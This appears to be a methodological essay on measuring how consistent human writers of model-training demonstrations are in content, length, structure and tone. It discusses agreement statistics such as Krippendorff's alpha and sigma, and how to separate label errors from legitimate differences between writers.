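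Computer-written summaries give some reason to think the topics mattered. Their average Pyramid score for initial summaries rose from 0.26 to 0.30, even though only about half of the 43 systems used the lists. On the other hand, every category in 2010 was well above the 2009 average overlap of 48%, and the lowest was 57%. This was true even of health and endangered resources, where the topics are continuing problems, not single events with a date and a place. In 2011 the writers again averaged 0.78 on 44 new topics, so the 2010 result wasn't due to a lucky choice of topics. But the new topics came from the same five categories, so the 2011 result can't separate the effect of the lists from that of the categories.

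Two smaller changes could also have contributed. The 2011 instructions included two sample summaries, annotated to show which phrase covered which aspect, while the 2008 instructions had no samples. If the 2010 writers saw similar samples, they had examples to copy as well as a list. In 2010, the assessors who extracted the facts also had to assign each one to an aspect, which may have changed how finely they divided the text.

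### The same articles with and without questions

The second experiment avoids the problem with topics. In *Neural Text Summarization*, Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019) had Mechanical Turk workers summarize each of 100 news articles under two kinds of instructions. In one condition, five people per article covered whatever they considered most important. In the other, five people per article had to include the answers to three questions that other workers had written for that article. Everyone also highlighted the sentences in the article that they had based their summary on.

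One article was about an auction at Sotheby's, where the letters that once hung above Yankee Stadium failed to sell. The questions were when the auction took place, who owned the letters, and when they had been installed. Two summaries written with the questions give the same details: the auction was on Wednesday, Reggie Jackson owns the letters, and they were there from 1976 to 2008. One free summary names Jackson and mentions other memorabilia for sale but leaves out the years, while another gives the years, Jackson's age and the minimum estimate. All four report that the letters found no buyer, though none of the questions covered this, so writers apparently don't need a rule to agree on the main point.

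The results for all 100 articles are average numbers of sentences per article:

| Sentences highlighted by | Free summary | Three questions |
|---|---|---|
| all five writers | 0.028 | 0.251 |
| at least four | 0.213 | 0.712 |
| at least three | 0.627 | 1.392 |
| at least two | 1.695 | 2.404 |
| at least one | 5.413 | 4.524 |

In 100 articles, all five writers without questions chose the same sentence about three times, compared with about 25 times for the five writers with questions. Those with questions also drew on fewer different sentences in total, although each highlighted slightly more.

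The overlap is the average number of sentences that two writers both highlighted, divided by the average number that each writer highlighted. Each column adds up to the number of highlights per article, because a sentence that four people highlighted appears in four rows. The total is 7.976 for the free summaries, or 1.60 per writer, and 9.283 for the summaries with questions, or 1.86 per writer. Subtracting each row from the one below it gives the number of sentences that exactly four, three or two people highlighted. For the free summaries, these are 0.185, 0.414 and 1.068, and all five people highlighted 0.028. Five people form ten pairs, and a sentence that five, four, three or two of them highlight is a match for ten, six, three or one of those pairs. The free summaries therefore have 0.28 + 1.11 + 1.24 + 1.07 = 3.70 matches, or 0.37 per pair, and 0.37 / 1.60 gives an overlap of 23%.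 The same steps for the summaries with questions give 8.33 matches, or 0.83 per pair, and an overlap of 45%.

The articles averaged 16.6 sentences, so people highlighting at random would overlap by about 10% in the free condition and 11% in the other. The true baseline for overlap is higher, because journalists put the important facts first. In a separate test by Kryściński and colleagues, nearly 60% of the information people marked as important was in the first third of the article. But this applies to both conditions, so it can't account for the difference between them.

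The questions nearly doubled the overlap, while NIST's lists raised it by roughly a third. The two sets of percentages aren't directly comparable, since one counts facts in summaries and the other counts sentences in articles. Two people can take the same fact from different sentences, and comparing their highlights would miss the match. The questions could also be expected to have a larger effect because NIST's writers had a description of the reader's needs even before they got the lists. In addition, each question in the auction example had one short answer, often found in one particular sentence, which people would naturally highlight. Requiring every answer to the tenant to name the capital of Peru would also raise agreement, so higher agreement is useful only if the reader needs the required content.

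Kryściński and colleagues don't describe assigning workers to the two conditions at random, so differences between the workers could explain some of the higher overlap. But both conditions used the same articles, and the overlap was so much higher with the questions that it is hard to believe they had no effect. Together with NIST's results, this is good evidence that requiring specific content leads writers to include more of the same information.

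The free writers also tended to use more words without adding information, while the summaries written with questions were more succinct and still read naturally. The researchers judged this by reading the summaries, not by counting words. Still, it suggests that the risk of padding depends on what a checklist requires. A required fact gives the writer something to say and perhaps a reason to stop afterwards, unlike a minimum length or a closing summary.

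### Who decides what to require

Someone has to write the requirements, and the amount of work differed greatly between the two experiments. Kryściński and colleagues needed three questions for each article. At that rate, a training set of 13,000 prompts would need 39,000 questions. NIST needed only five lists for 46 topics. A developer could similarly write one list for all prompts in which someone wants money back, covering what they are owed, the deadline for claiming it, the next step, and what to do if the other side refuses. A general list like this will sometimes include things that don't apply, which is presumably why NIST required an aspect only if the articles had information about it.

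NIST based its aspects on topics and human summaries from 2001 to 2009, so it was largely asking writers for what earlier writers had tended to include anyway. This probably made the lists easier to follow and less likely to displace important content. A developer could do the same by collecting some answers under open-ended instructions, counting the facts in them, and having an expert decide which facts every answer should contain. Without the expert, a common mistake might become a requirement.

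### Longer answers, other sources and tone

NIST's 100-word limit made the effect of its lists larger than it might be for a typical demonstration. A summary in 2010 contained about 14 facts, and the required ones took up most of the space. If the limit had been 200 words, and writers had filled the second half with 14 more facts of their own choice, a fifth of them shared between any two people, two writers would have had about 11.5 of 28 facts in common. The overlap would have been 41% instead of 62% with the same list. The tenant checklist allows up to 250 words, so its writers would have plenty of room to differ after meeting every requirement.

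The summary writers also worked from the same articles, and NIST told them not to draw on specialised knowledge. Someone answering the tenant has to rely on what they know or can look up. Writers who are required to state the deadline for a claim will agree only if they find the same deadline, and they won't if they have different countries in mind.

Neither experiment measured whether the writers sounded alike. NIST's assessors rated readability, and people's initial summaries averaged 4.79 out of 5 in 2008 and 4.91 in 2010, but these scores show only that nearly all of them were clear and grammatical. News summaries are expected to be neutral in tone in any case, while one writer might offer the tenant sympathy and another a brisk list of steps. Kryściński and colleagues noticed that people put similar content in quite different words. Two summaries of an attack, one written like a police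 log and the other like a tabloid story, could include the same facts and get the same Pyramid score.

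## Measuring variation in length, structure and tone

To tell an answer written like a police log from one written like a tabloid story, a developer also has to measure the length, structure and tone of the answers. Software can do much of this cheaply, but the results are harder to interpret. When every writer follows the same template, some measures automatically improve, while one popular measure can get worse.

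### Length

Suppose three writers answer the tenant in 120, 240 and 480 words under the open-ended instructions, and three others use 160, 200 and 240 words under the checklist. Raw word counts would give long answers too much influence, because going from 240 to 480 words adds twice as many words as going from 120 to 240, although both double the length. Logarithms treat the two doublings as equal. The natural logs of the open-ended lengths are 4.79, 5.48 and 6.17, with a standard deviation of 0.69. Those of the checklist lengths are 5.08, 5.30 and 5.48, with a standard deviation of 0.20. A typical open-ended answer is therefore longer or shorter than average by a factor of 2 (e to the power 0.69), and a typical checklist answer by a factor of 1.22.

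Taking the logarithm of length matters even more in real datasets such as InstructGPT's, where a few very long answers must account for most of the spread.

The word limit by itself produces the fall from 0.69 to 0.20, so the fall isn't evidence that the checklist succeeded. The log of 250 is 0.51 higher than the log of 150, so in a large group that obeys the limit, the standard deviation can't exceed half of that, about 0.26, whatever the writers think the tenant needs. One writer may be padding three sentences of advice to reach 150 words while another cuts a page of it to fit within 250. The lower figure shows that people kept to the limit, which a reviewer could have checked directly.

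Separating the variation by source is more informative. With 60 prompts and 20 writers per group, the log length of an answer can be treated as the sum of an overall average, a part for the prompt, a part for the writer, and a remainder. The *writer effect* on length is the variance of the writer part, which is the variation due to stable differences between writers.

Pairs of answers are enough to estimate all three. For each pair, take the difference in log length, square it and halve it. The average over many pairs estimates the variance of whatever the two answers don't share. Two answers to different prompts by different writers share nothing, so their average contains all three parts. Two writers' answers to the same prompt share the prompt part, and one writer's answers to two prompts share the writer part. Subtraction then gives each part separately, as in these invented figures:

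| | Open-ended | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts, different writers | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Same prompt, different writers | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| Same writer, different prompts | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| Prompt part (first row minus second) | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Writer part (first row minus third) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Remainder | 0.28 | 0.02 |

Under the open-ended instructions, prompts account for nearly half of the variance in length, because some questions need more words than others. Under the checklist, the variance due to prompts almost disappears. The developer may have wanted writers to be more alike, but probably didn't want quick and complicated questions to get answers of the same length.

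The open-ended column also shows how much coaching could achieve. The writer part makes up 0.20 of the 0.48 variance among answers to the same prompt, or 42%, because some people are wordy about everything. The remaining 0.28 is harder to reduce. It combines writers' different views of particular prompts with inconsistency in each writer's own answers, and the repeated answers can separate the two. If the halved squared difference between a writer's two answers to the same prompt averages 0.10, inconsistency accounts for 0.10 of the 0.28, and the other 0.18 comes from people treating particular prompts differently.

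A sample of twenty writers gives only a rough estimate of the writer part. If their habits are normally distributed, an estimate of 0.20 is compatible with true values from about 0.12 to 0.43, and other noise would widen that range.

*Levene's test* is a standard way to check whether one group of values varies less than another, by comparing how far the values in each group lie from that group's median. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) used it to compare the variance of a writing complexity score before and after the language model GPT-3.5 rewrote people's documents. For Reddit documents rewritten for clarity, the variance fell from 0.0095 to 0.0058 (p < 0.001). In the tenant example, the average distance from the median is 0.46 on the log scale for the open-ended answers and 0.14 for the checklist answers. But the test assumes that all answers are independent, so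 a writer with 12 answers would count as 12 people. Resampling writers and prompts, as was done for content overlap, avoids this problem and works equally well for lengths.

A correlation between two writers' answer lengths can also mislead. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes Pearson's correlation, which measures linear association, from the *intraclass correlation*, which also measures absolute agreement. If Ben's answers are always twice as long as Anna's, the Pearson correlation between their log lengths is 1, but the intraclass correlation is lower because their lengths never match.

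The intraclass correlation is the variance due to prompts divided by the total variance. That gives 0.42 / 0.90 = 0.47 for the open-ended group and 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.20 for the checklist group. The checklist writers agree less by this measure, even though their examples are much closer in length. The same thing can happen when software compares whole texts.

### Structure

A script can count list items, headings and paragraphs. For each prompt, the developer can report what share of the answers contain a list and how much the number of steps varies. These counts are easy to produce and repeatable, but they only detect formatting. If Carla writes "ask for a list of deductions, then set a deadline, and go to court if that fails", she gives the tenant three steps, but the script counts none. Answers with equal counts can also differ in content, as Anna's and Ben's do: each has four steps, but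 the advice is different.

Measuring the order of the parts takes more work, because someone has to label each part of an answer, for example as sympathy, direct answer, steps, caveat or summary. Two answers can then be compared by counting the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one sequence of labels into the other. Suppose Anna's sequence is direct answer, steps, caveat, summary, and Carla's is sympathy, direct answer, steps. Turning Anna's sequence into Carla's takes three changes, because sympathy has to be added and the caveat and summary removed. Dividing by four, the length of the longer sequence, gives a distance of 0.75.

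This measure doesn't capture how long each part is, so one sentence of sympathy counts the same as a paragraph of it. The labels also require judgment. A warning inside a step could count as a caveat or as part of the step, so the developer needs a second person to label some of the answers.

The tenant checklist requires a direct answer first and a closing summary last, so a smaller distance in the checklist group is partly due to writers following those requirements. Comparing only the parts in between would show whether the writers also made similar choices where the checklist left them free to differ.

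### Tone

To measure tone, people have to read the answers. They can rate each one from 1 to 5 for warmth and formality, without knowing which instructions its writer had. Numbered steps would reveal which answers came from the checklist group, so someone should remove the formatting first. A closing summary will still be a clue, but removing it might change the tone, so the ratings can't be completely blind.

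The developer wants to know whether different writers' answers get similar ratings. This is separate from whether raters agree about the same answer, which shows whether the scale works. If raters disagree a lot, some of the apparent difference between writers will be noise, so the open-ended and checklist groups need the same raters and the same number of ratings per answer.

*Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) measured the first kind with an index that compares the variance of the ratings with the largest variance possible. In its simplest form:

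r = 1 − (observed variance / maximum variance)

On a five-point scale, the maximum variance is 4, which occurs when half the raters choose 1 and half choose 5. The study covered several kinds of text and reported an overall agreement of 0.84. Agreement was lower for paraphrases, at 0.70 to 0.77, and for the clarity of summaries, at 0.68. These ratings measured quality, and tone could be harder or easier to rate.

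The index can be high even when raters cannot detect differences in tone. If they chose between 3 and 4 by tossing a coin, the variance would be 0.25 and the index would be 0.94, although the ratings would contain no information about the answers. This matters here because few answers to a tenant will be very cold or very effusive, so most ratings will probably fall near the middle and the index will be high regardless.

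Raters who must rank the answers to a prompt from coolest to warmest have to distinguish between them. *Graph2Counsel* (2026) had experts rank sets of machine-written counselling dialogues and used a version of Krippendorff's alpha to measure their agreement, counting a two-rank difference as larger than a one-rank difference. Alpha was about 0.70 for most qualities. For safety, the study instead reported percentage agreement, because unsafe sessions were too rare for alpha to be reliable. Percentage agreement would also be better for a fault such as rudeness, which may appear in only a few answers.

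But ranks can't show whether instructions made the tone more uniform, because four answers get ranks from 1 to 4 whether they sound almost identical or completely different. The developer can use ranks to check whether raters hear the same differences, but needs ratings to measure how large those differences are. The developer can then average the ratings for each answer and split the variance of those averages by prompt and writer, as with the lengths.

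### Recognising the writer

Counts and ratings only cover the features someone thought to include. Another approach is to train a classifier to predict who wrote each answer. With 20 writers in a group, random guessing is right 5% of the time. If the classifier does much better, the writers have stable habits that persist despite the instructions.

The classifier has to work on new prompts. A developer could train it on the answers to 45 of the 60 prompts, test it on the answers to the other 15, and repeat this with different splits. Otherwise, a writer's first answer to the tenant could be in the training set and the second in the test set, and the classifier might match them by their advice.

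*Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) gives some reason to think this could work. It compared how often 12 *New York Times* writers, each with more than 100 sentences in the data, used different grammatical constructions. The writers differed more from each other than from language models, and they varied most in the grammatical types of words they chose. All 12 wrote for the same newspaper and presumably followed its house style, so shared rules evidently leave room for personal habits. Some of the difference may come from subject matter, though, because sports and political reporters need different kinds of sentences.

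A classifier's accuracy doesn't show which features it relies on. These may be British spelling or double spaces after full stops, which a user would hardly care about. Accuracy may also be low simply because about nine training answers per writer are too few to learn from. The result is therefore most useful for comparing the two sets of instructions, with the same classifier and the same number of answers for each.

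### Distances between whole texts

*Production variability* is how much two people's texts for the same prompt differ in words, grammar or meaning. In *What Comes Next?*, Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues (2023) explain that people may want to communicate different things or may put the same thing in different words. In their translation data, ten people translated "reacted cautiously" into German in six different ways, although the English had settled what they had to communicate. By contrast, a writer who asks which country the tenant lives in and a writer who drafts a letter have different aims.

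Giulianelli and colleagues used three distances, each ranging from 0 to 1. Such distances can compare two versions of the same advice, such as "Ask for the deductions in writing" and "Request the deductions in writing".

1. The lexical distance is the share of words that have no match in the other text. Here "ask", "for" and "request" are unmatched, and the two sentences contain 11 words in total, so the distance is 3/11, or 0.27.
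2. The syntactic distance applies the same calculation to parts of speech, taken two at a time. The first sentence begins with a verb and a preposition, and the second with a verb and an article. Three of the nine pairs in the two sentences are unmatched, which gives 0.33.
3. The semantic distance uses a language model that converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists. It should be small for these sentences.

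They applied these distances to people's texts from four tasks. Variability was low in translation and text simplification, where the writer has to preserve the content of a source, and highest in dialogue on all three distances. Stories varied little in grammar, but their variation in words and meaning was closer to that of dialogue. The kind of task therefore strongly affects how similar people's texts are. If a developer gives the checklist group more translation prompts, that group will write more consistently whatever the checklist contains. This is another reason to give both groups the same prompts, and the developer should also report results separately for each kind of prompt.

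How the datasets were built also affected the results. For the dialogues, two or three people each wrote up to three alternative replies, so some pairs compare two replies by the same person. Giulianelli and colleagues note that people who write several replies can monitor how diverse their replies are. The people simplifying texts had instructions to use varied kinds of rewriting, which probably explains why their grammar varied more than the translators' did. The story writers could read each other's work on Reddit, and one prompt required all the stories to take place in the same fictional world. Writers of demonstrations should therefore work without seeing each other's answers, unless the developer wants to measure the effect of sharing them.

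Length may also explain part of the difference between the tasks. The dialogue replies averaged about 11 words and the stories about 660. Two long texts will both contain common words such as "the" and "was", while two short replies may share none.

The lexical distance also depends on how much two texts differ in length. If one answer has 120 words and the other has 480, at least 360 of their combined 600 words are unmatched, so the distance can't be below 0.60 even if the longer answer contains all of the shorter one. For answers of 160 and 240 words, the minimum is 0.20. The word limit in the checklist can therefore reduce the lexical distance without anyone choosing more similar words. To check for this, the developer can compare only pairs of similar length, such as those where the longer answer is at most a quarter longer than the shorter one.

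Shared words can also reduce the distance between embeddings, because an embedding model gives texts with the same words similar lists of numbers. *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025) compared people's and language models' answers to creativity tests, such as listing unusual uses for an everyday object. The models' answers were much closer together, which the study attributes at least partly to shared words. Two checklist answers may likewise have a low semantic distance because both contain the required phrase "in summary". Removing the required parts before computing the distances would show how much they contribute.

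Average distances also can't show whether two groups write about different things. In *Who Thinks First?* (2026), people wrote essays alone or with a chatbot in one of three arrangements. Essays written alone had a dispersion in meaning of 0.179, and those in the three chatbot conditions had 0.187 or 0.188, so access to a chatbot hardly changed how varied the essays were. Essays written entirely by AI had a dispersion of only 0.065. But the average position along the main direction in which all the essays varied differed between the conditions. The open-ended and checklist answers could likewise be equally varied even if one group were mostly about courts and the other mostly about letters.

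Even two groups with identical instructions will differ slightly by chance. To estimate how much, Giulianelli and colleagues divided the texts for each prompt into two separate samples and compared the distances within each. On average, the values in one set of distances would have to shift by about 0.03 to 0.05 to match the other, depending on the task and the type of distance. They couldn't do this for the dialogues, because five replies were too few to divide. A developer with only four answers per prompt could still divide the open-ended writers into two halves and compare them, but would have to pool the distances from all the prompts. A difference of that size between the open-ended and checklist groups would be little evidence that the instructions had an effect.

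### Correcting for chance

Suppose the average distance between two answers to the same prompt is 0.60. That could be close or far apart, depending on how different two unrelated answers would be. *Chance-corrected agreement* compares answers to the same prompt with texts paired at random. The usual coefficient is Krippendorff's alpha, which works for free text if the developer supplies a distance function:

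α = 1 − (Dₒ / Dₑ)

Dₒ, the observed disagreement, is the average distance between two answers to the same prompt. Dₑ, the expected disagreement, is the average distance between answers to different prompts. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) explains that alpha uses the same scale as kappa and that negative values mean systematic disagreement. Alpha also works when people do only some of the items, so it suits an experiment in which each writer answers 12 of the 60 prompts.

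In that experiment, each group's 240 answers form 360 pairs that share a prompt and 28,320 that don't. In 1,320 of the pairs with different prompts, both answers are by the same writer. These will tend to be closer because of the writer's habits, so it makes sense to leave them out and compute Dₑ from the other 27,000.

Now suppose the developer finds these values:

| | Same prompt, Dₒ | Different prompts, Dₑ | α |
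|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Checklist | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.18 |

Under the checklist, distances between answers to the same prompt fell by 25%, but alpha is lower because distances between answers to different prompts fell by 31%. Whether two answers share a prompt therefore predicts their similarity less well. For example, the checklist makes the answer to the tenant resemble the answer to someone with a broken boiler, since both have numbered steps, a caveat and a closing summary.

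A developer who reports only alpha would conclude that the checklist made writers less consistent, while one who reports only the same-prompt distance would conclude that it made them more consistent and might not notice that the gain came from a template. The simplest solution is to report both distances along with alpha. Using the open-ended Dₑ for both groups doesn't solve the problem, because the resulting checklist alpha of 1 − 0.45/0.80 = 0.44 would count the shared template as agreement about the tenant.

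The intraclass correlation for length fell for the same reason. It is alpha computed on log lengths, with half the squared difference as the distance, which gives 1 − 0.48/0.90 = 0.47 for the open-ended group and 1 − 0.04/0.05 = 0.20 for the checklist group.

Alpha also depends on the choice of prompts. If all 60 concern rented flats, answers to different prompts will share much of their vocabulary, which lowers Dₑ and therefore alpha. If the prompts are a mixture of tenancy law, recipes and poems, alpha will be higher even if the same writers are equally consistent. Alpha values from different sets of prompts therefore can't be compared.

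### Choosing a distance function

Braylan, Alonso and Lease (2022) further argue in *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* that it is hard to say what counts as a good alpha value, and that alpha is a poor guide to choosing a distance function.

Both problems arise because alpha uses only averages. If same-prompt distances average 0.40 and different-prompt distances average 0.60, alpha is 0.33 no matter how widely the distances vary around those averages. If they vary widely, many same-prompt pairs will be no closer than different-prompt pairs, whereas if they are tightly clustered, almost every same-prompt pair will be closer than any different-prompt pair.

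Braylan and colleagues propose an alternative measure of agreement, σ (sigma), which is the share of same-prompt pairs that are closer together than nearly all pairs of unrelated texts. In the tenant experiment, the developer would find the distance that only 5% of the 27,000 different-prompt pairs fall below. If that distance is 0.65, and 252 of the 360 same-prompt pairs fall below it, σ is 252/360, or 0.70. Braylan and colleagues also smooth the distribution of distances between unrelated texts before finding the threshold. For two invented datasets that both have an alpha of 0.33, σ is 0.26 when the distances are widely spread and 0.98 when they are tightly clustered.

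They choose the distance function with the highest Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, because a good function should separate same-item pairs from different-item pairs. To compute KS, they compare the share of same-item pairs at or below each possible distance with the share of different-item pairs, and take the largest gap. Earlier methods required researchers to simulate mistakes in the data and check whether the measured agreement fell, which is difficult when the data are pieces of writing.

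They tested this on seven kinds of task. One consisted of 2,490 translations of 250 Japanese sentences into English by 70 people:

| Distance function | α | KS | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levenshtein: word changes needed to turn one text into the other | 0.28 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| BLEU: shared word sequences | 0.18 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| GLEU: a version of BLEU for single sentences | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| BERTScore: similarity of words in context, from a language model | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

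KS and σ rank the functions as Braylan and colleagues expected from earlier research, with BERTScore best and Levenshtein worst, but alpha ranks Levenshtein above BLEU and GLEU. No value of alpha reaches 0.667, the minimum acceptable value Krippendorff suggested, although he expected that such guidelines would probably not extend to data like translations. So an alpha of 0.3 for demonstrations wouldn't be alarming in itself.

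Another of their tests, in which people drew boxes around objects in photographs, supports the earlier doubt about counting steps. Comparing only the number of boxes gave a σ of 0.37, while comparing their positions gave 0.87, so a distance function that ignores most of what people did can hide most of their agreement.

However, choosing by KS favors functions that detect what a text is about, which is a drawback when comparing instructions. A function that only looked for the word "landlord" would separate the tenant answers from a set of recipes very well, but would not help distinguish Anna's advice from Ben's. Including several closely related prompts, such as one about a deposit and one about an unpaid repair bill, makes the test harder and more informative.

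KS is unsuitable for choosing a measure of tone. If writers' warmth doesn't depend on the prompt, answers to the same prompt will be no closer in tone than answers to different prompts, so even a perfect measure of warmth would have a low KS. It is better to check whether a tone measure matches people's ratings.

The template problem also affects σ. A checklist that makes answers to different prompts more alike lowers the 5% threshold, so a same-prompt pair has to be closer to count. But if the checklist also makes the distances between those answers less varied, σ might rise while alpha falls. Braylan and colleagues describe σ as a lower bound on agreement, and recommend investigating a low value rather than discarding the data.

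The developer should choose the distance function before seeing the results. *From Variance to Invariance* (2026), a study of how people annotate stories about the causes of inflation in the news, combined six ways of representing the annotations with three types of distance and obtained 18 values of alpha for a single task. With that many to choose from, the developer could easily find one that favours either set of instructions. A pilot with a few prompts that don't appear in the main experiment would let the developer compare functions without this risk.

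### What other studies report

Published agreement scores would help a developer judge whether a value is normal, but they are often missing. In the survey by Kunilovskaya and colleagues, 40% of the annotation tasks from 2018 to 2025 named an agreement measure. The share rose from 34% in 2018–2021 to 42% in 2022–2025. Krippendorff's alpha was the most common measure in the later period, used in 289 tasks.

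We can learn little about writing from these percentages, because the language model that extracted the information from the papers was instructed to record agreement as "Not reported" whenever people had produced free text. A paper that measured agreement between writers would therefore be counted as if it hadn't. The survey includes 303 tasks in which people wrote or rewrote text. If the model followed its instructions for all of them, excluding them raises the share that reported agreement to about 45%.

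The model also made mistakes. It named the same agreement measure as the researchers in 84% of the tasks they checked. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also warn that their reporting rates may be too high, because they searched for papers that mention annotation in their title or abstract.

A developer comparing two sets of writing instructions will therefore find few published scores to use as a standard. The most useful comparison will be between the two groups in the same experiment.

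As *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* notes, no single measure fully captures the quality of annotations. Each measure below needs the figures beside it to be interpretable:

| What to compare | Measure | Report alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Overlap in facts between answers to the same prompt | Number of facts per answer |
| Length | Standard deviation of log word counts for the same prompt | Any word limit; prompt, writer and remainder variance |
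| Structure | Share of answers with lists; differences in the order of parts | Which features the instructions required |
| Tone | Differences between writers in blind ratings | How well raters agreed on the same answer |
| Writer's habits | Classifier accuracy on new prompts | Accuracy of random guessing; answers per writer |
| Whole text | Average same-prompt distance in words, grammar and meaning | Average different-prompt distance; α and σ |

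## Telling errors from legitimate differences

All of these measures compare answers only with one another, not with the facts or the tenant's needs, so they can't show how many answers are wrong. If one writer drafts a letter for the tenant and another explains small-claims courts, their answers will be far apart by every measure, yet both may get the deposit back. If four writers all give Ben's advice to hold back the last month's rent, their answers will all be useless even though they agree closely.

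In NIST's 2008 summaries, two writers shared only about 44% of their facts, but the summaries averaged 4.62 out of 5 for responsiveness, so the 56% the writers didn't share was clearly not an error rate.

*Label noise* in demonstrations means answers that a model should not imitate because they are wrong, unsupported or poorly done. Disagreement is a poor measure of label noise, partly because some tasks leave more room for different responses than others. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that crowd workers disagreed more about texts that had also divided other people than about texts on which those people had all agreed.

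### Asking annotators to judge their own labels

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) separated errors from legitimate differences in a labelling task. Four annotators read 500 pairs of English sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. They could choose more than one label and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each, producing 1,933 in total. At least a month later, the same four people judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense for its label, without being told who had written it. A label counted as an error if everyone who had chosen it rejected their own explanation for it.

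In one pair, newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents according to the first sentence, and can cost as much as $5 according to the second. Two annotators chose "neither" because the first sentence gives no maximum price. A third said the second sentence followed from the first, and the fourth said it contradicted the first. Both later rejected their own explanations, but two of the other three annotators accepted the explanation for the contradiction, which shows that even careful reviewers don't always agree on what is an error.

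Counting each different label once per pair, the 500 pairs originally had 878 labels, of which 129 (15%) were errors by this definition. Removing them left an average of 1.5 labels per pair, so much of the disagreement was legitimate. Removing the explanations that annotators rejected raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50. Keeping only the explanations that at least two of the other three annotators accepted raised it to 0.69, but still left an average of 1.28 labels per pair.

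Unusual labels were more likely to be errors, but many were legitimate. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the labels by how few of the four annotators had chosen them, 42 of the first 100 were errors. Deleting those 100 would have removed 58 legitimate labels. Ranking by the choices of 100 crowd workers put 35 errors in the first 100, and ranking by the other annotators' judgments of the explanations put 47 there.

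A re-analysis of the same data in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* found that whether ambiguous pairs had more errors depended on how an error was defined. The odds of an error were nine times higher for ambiguous pairs when an error meant any label that differed from the consensus, but about a third lower when it meant a label that the annotator later rejected. The first figure is partly circular, because the study inferred ambiguity from the pattern of annotations. But a developer who treats the majority's answer as correct will tend to find the most "errors" on prompts that have several good answers.

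A writer can also differ consistently from others without being wrong. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, trained a classifier to recognise four annotators from their labels and explanations. It was right 57.3% of the time with a single annotation and 96.4% with groups of 50, compared with 25% for guessing. Chen and colleagues treat the annotators' different responses as valid alternatives, so a large writer effect isn't evidence of label noise.

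Weber-Genzel and colleagues expect their method to work on other tasks, but they didn't test it on any. It would be harder to use on long answers. A 200-word answer to the tenant may contain four good steps and one wrong deadline, and the writer would have to explain each of them. Writers also won't reject their own mistakes if they still believe them. Of the explanations for "neither" that at least one person rejected, 60% were rejected only by annotators who hadn't written them. For demonstrations, it makes more sense to have people other than the writer judge the answers.

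### A review procedure

For the tenant experiment, the review could work like this:

1. Mix the answers from both groups, and show reviewers each answer with its prompt but not the instructions or the writer's name.
2. Ask whether the answer is acceptable for this user, with "unsure" as an option. Reviewers should look up any fact they aren't certain of.
3. For each rejected answer, ask for the reason and the sentence at fault. The answer may be wrong, make a claim that nothing supports, leave out something the user needs, or not fit the question. "I would have written it differently" is not a reason.
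4. Have a second reviewer judge a random sample of the accepted answers and of the rejected ones, without seeing the first verdicts.
5. Ask a specialist, here a tenancy lawyer, to settle the disagreements and the unsure cases.

The formatting should probably stay in, unlike in the tone ratings, because layout affects how useful an answer is. The specialist should also check a few answers on which the reviewers agreed, since both reviewers may share a mistaken belief about deposits.

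### A worked example

Suppose reviewers judge all 240 answers in each group, and someone else separately checks them against the five requirements of the tenant checklist. These are invented results:

| | Checklist group: useful | Checklist group: not useful | Open-ended group: useful | Open-ended group: not useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All requirements met | 178 | 38 | 18 | 2 |
| At least one not met | 14 | 10 | 168 | 52 |

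In the checklist group, 90% of answers meet every requirement, but 20% are not useful. A developer who checked only compliance would accept 38 of the 48 answers that are not useful and reject 14 useful ones. Compliance is an even worse guide to usefulness in the open-ended group, where 168 of the 186 useful answers fail the checklist.

The overall noise rates are similar, at 20% with the checklist and 22.5% without. The reasons for rejection differ much more:

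| Reason for rejection | Checklist | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Something the user needs is missing | 12 (5%) | 36 (15%) |
| Any other fault | 36 (15%) | 18 (7.5%) |

The checklist reminds writers to include steps and a caveat, so they leave out less. But it also leads some to give standard advice that doesn't fit, such as telling a tenant who has already sent two letters to start with a letter. The share of answers that meet every requirement but aren't useful rises from 0.8% to 15.8%, though much of that increase is automatic because hardly anyone in the open-ended group meets every requirement. The rise in other faults from 7.5% to 15% is better evidence that the checklist does harm.

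If the answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in overall noise would run from 5 points in favour of the open-ended instructions to 10 points in favour of the checklist, so we can't tell which group has more noise. The intervals for the two kinds of fault exclude zero, with omissions falling by 5 to 15 points with the checklist and other faults rising by 2 to 13. The true intervals are wider because each writer contributed 12 answers, so the developer should resample writers and prompts here too.

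These figures also assume that the first reviewer was always right. Suppose the second reviewer checks 30 of the 48 rejected checklist answers and 60 of the 192 accepted ones. After the lawyer settles the disagreements, 27 of the 30 rejections stand, and 3 of the 60 accepted answers turn out to be bad. The corrected noise rate is

0.20 × 27/30 + 0.80 × 3/60 = 0.18 + 0.04 = 22%

The corrected noise rate has a confidence interval of about 15% to 29%, compared with 15% to 25% before the correction. Most of the additional uncertainty comes from the accepted answers. Each one in the sample represents 3.2 in the group, so a single missed error adds 1.3 points to the noise rate. Having the second reviewer check only the rejected answers is therefore a mistake.

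### True statements that a model shouldn't learn

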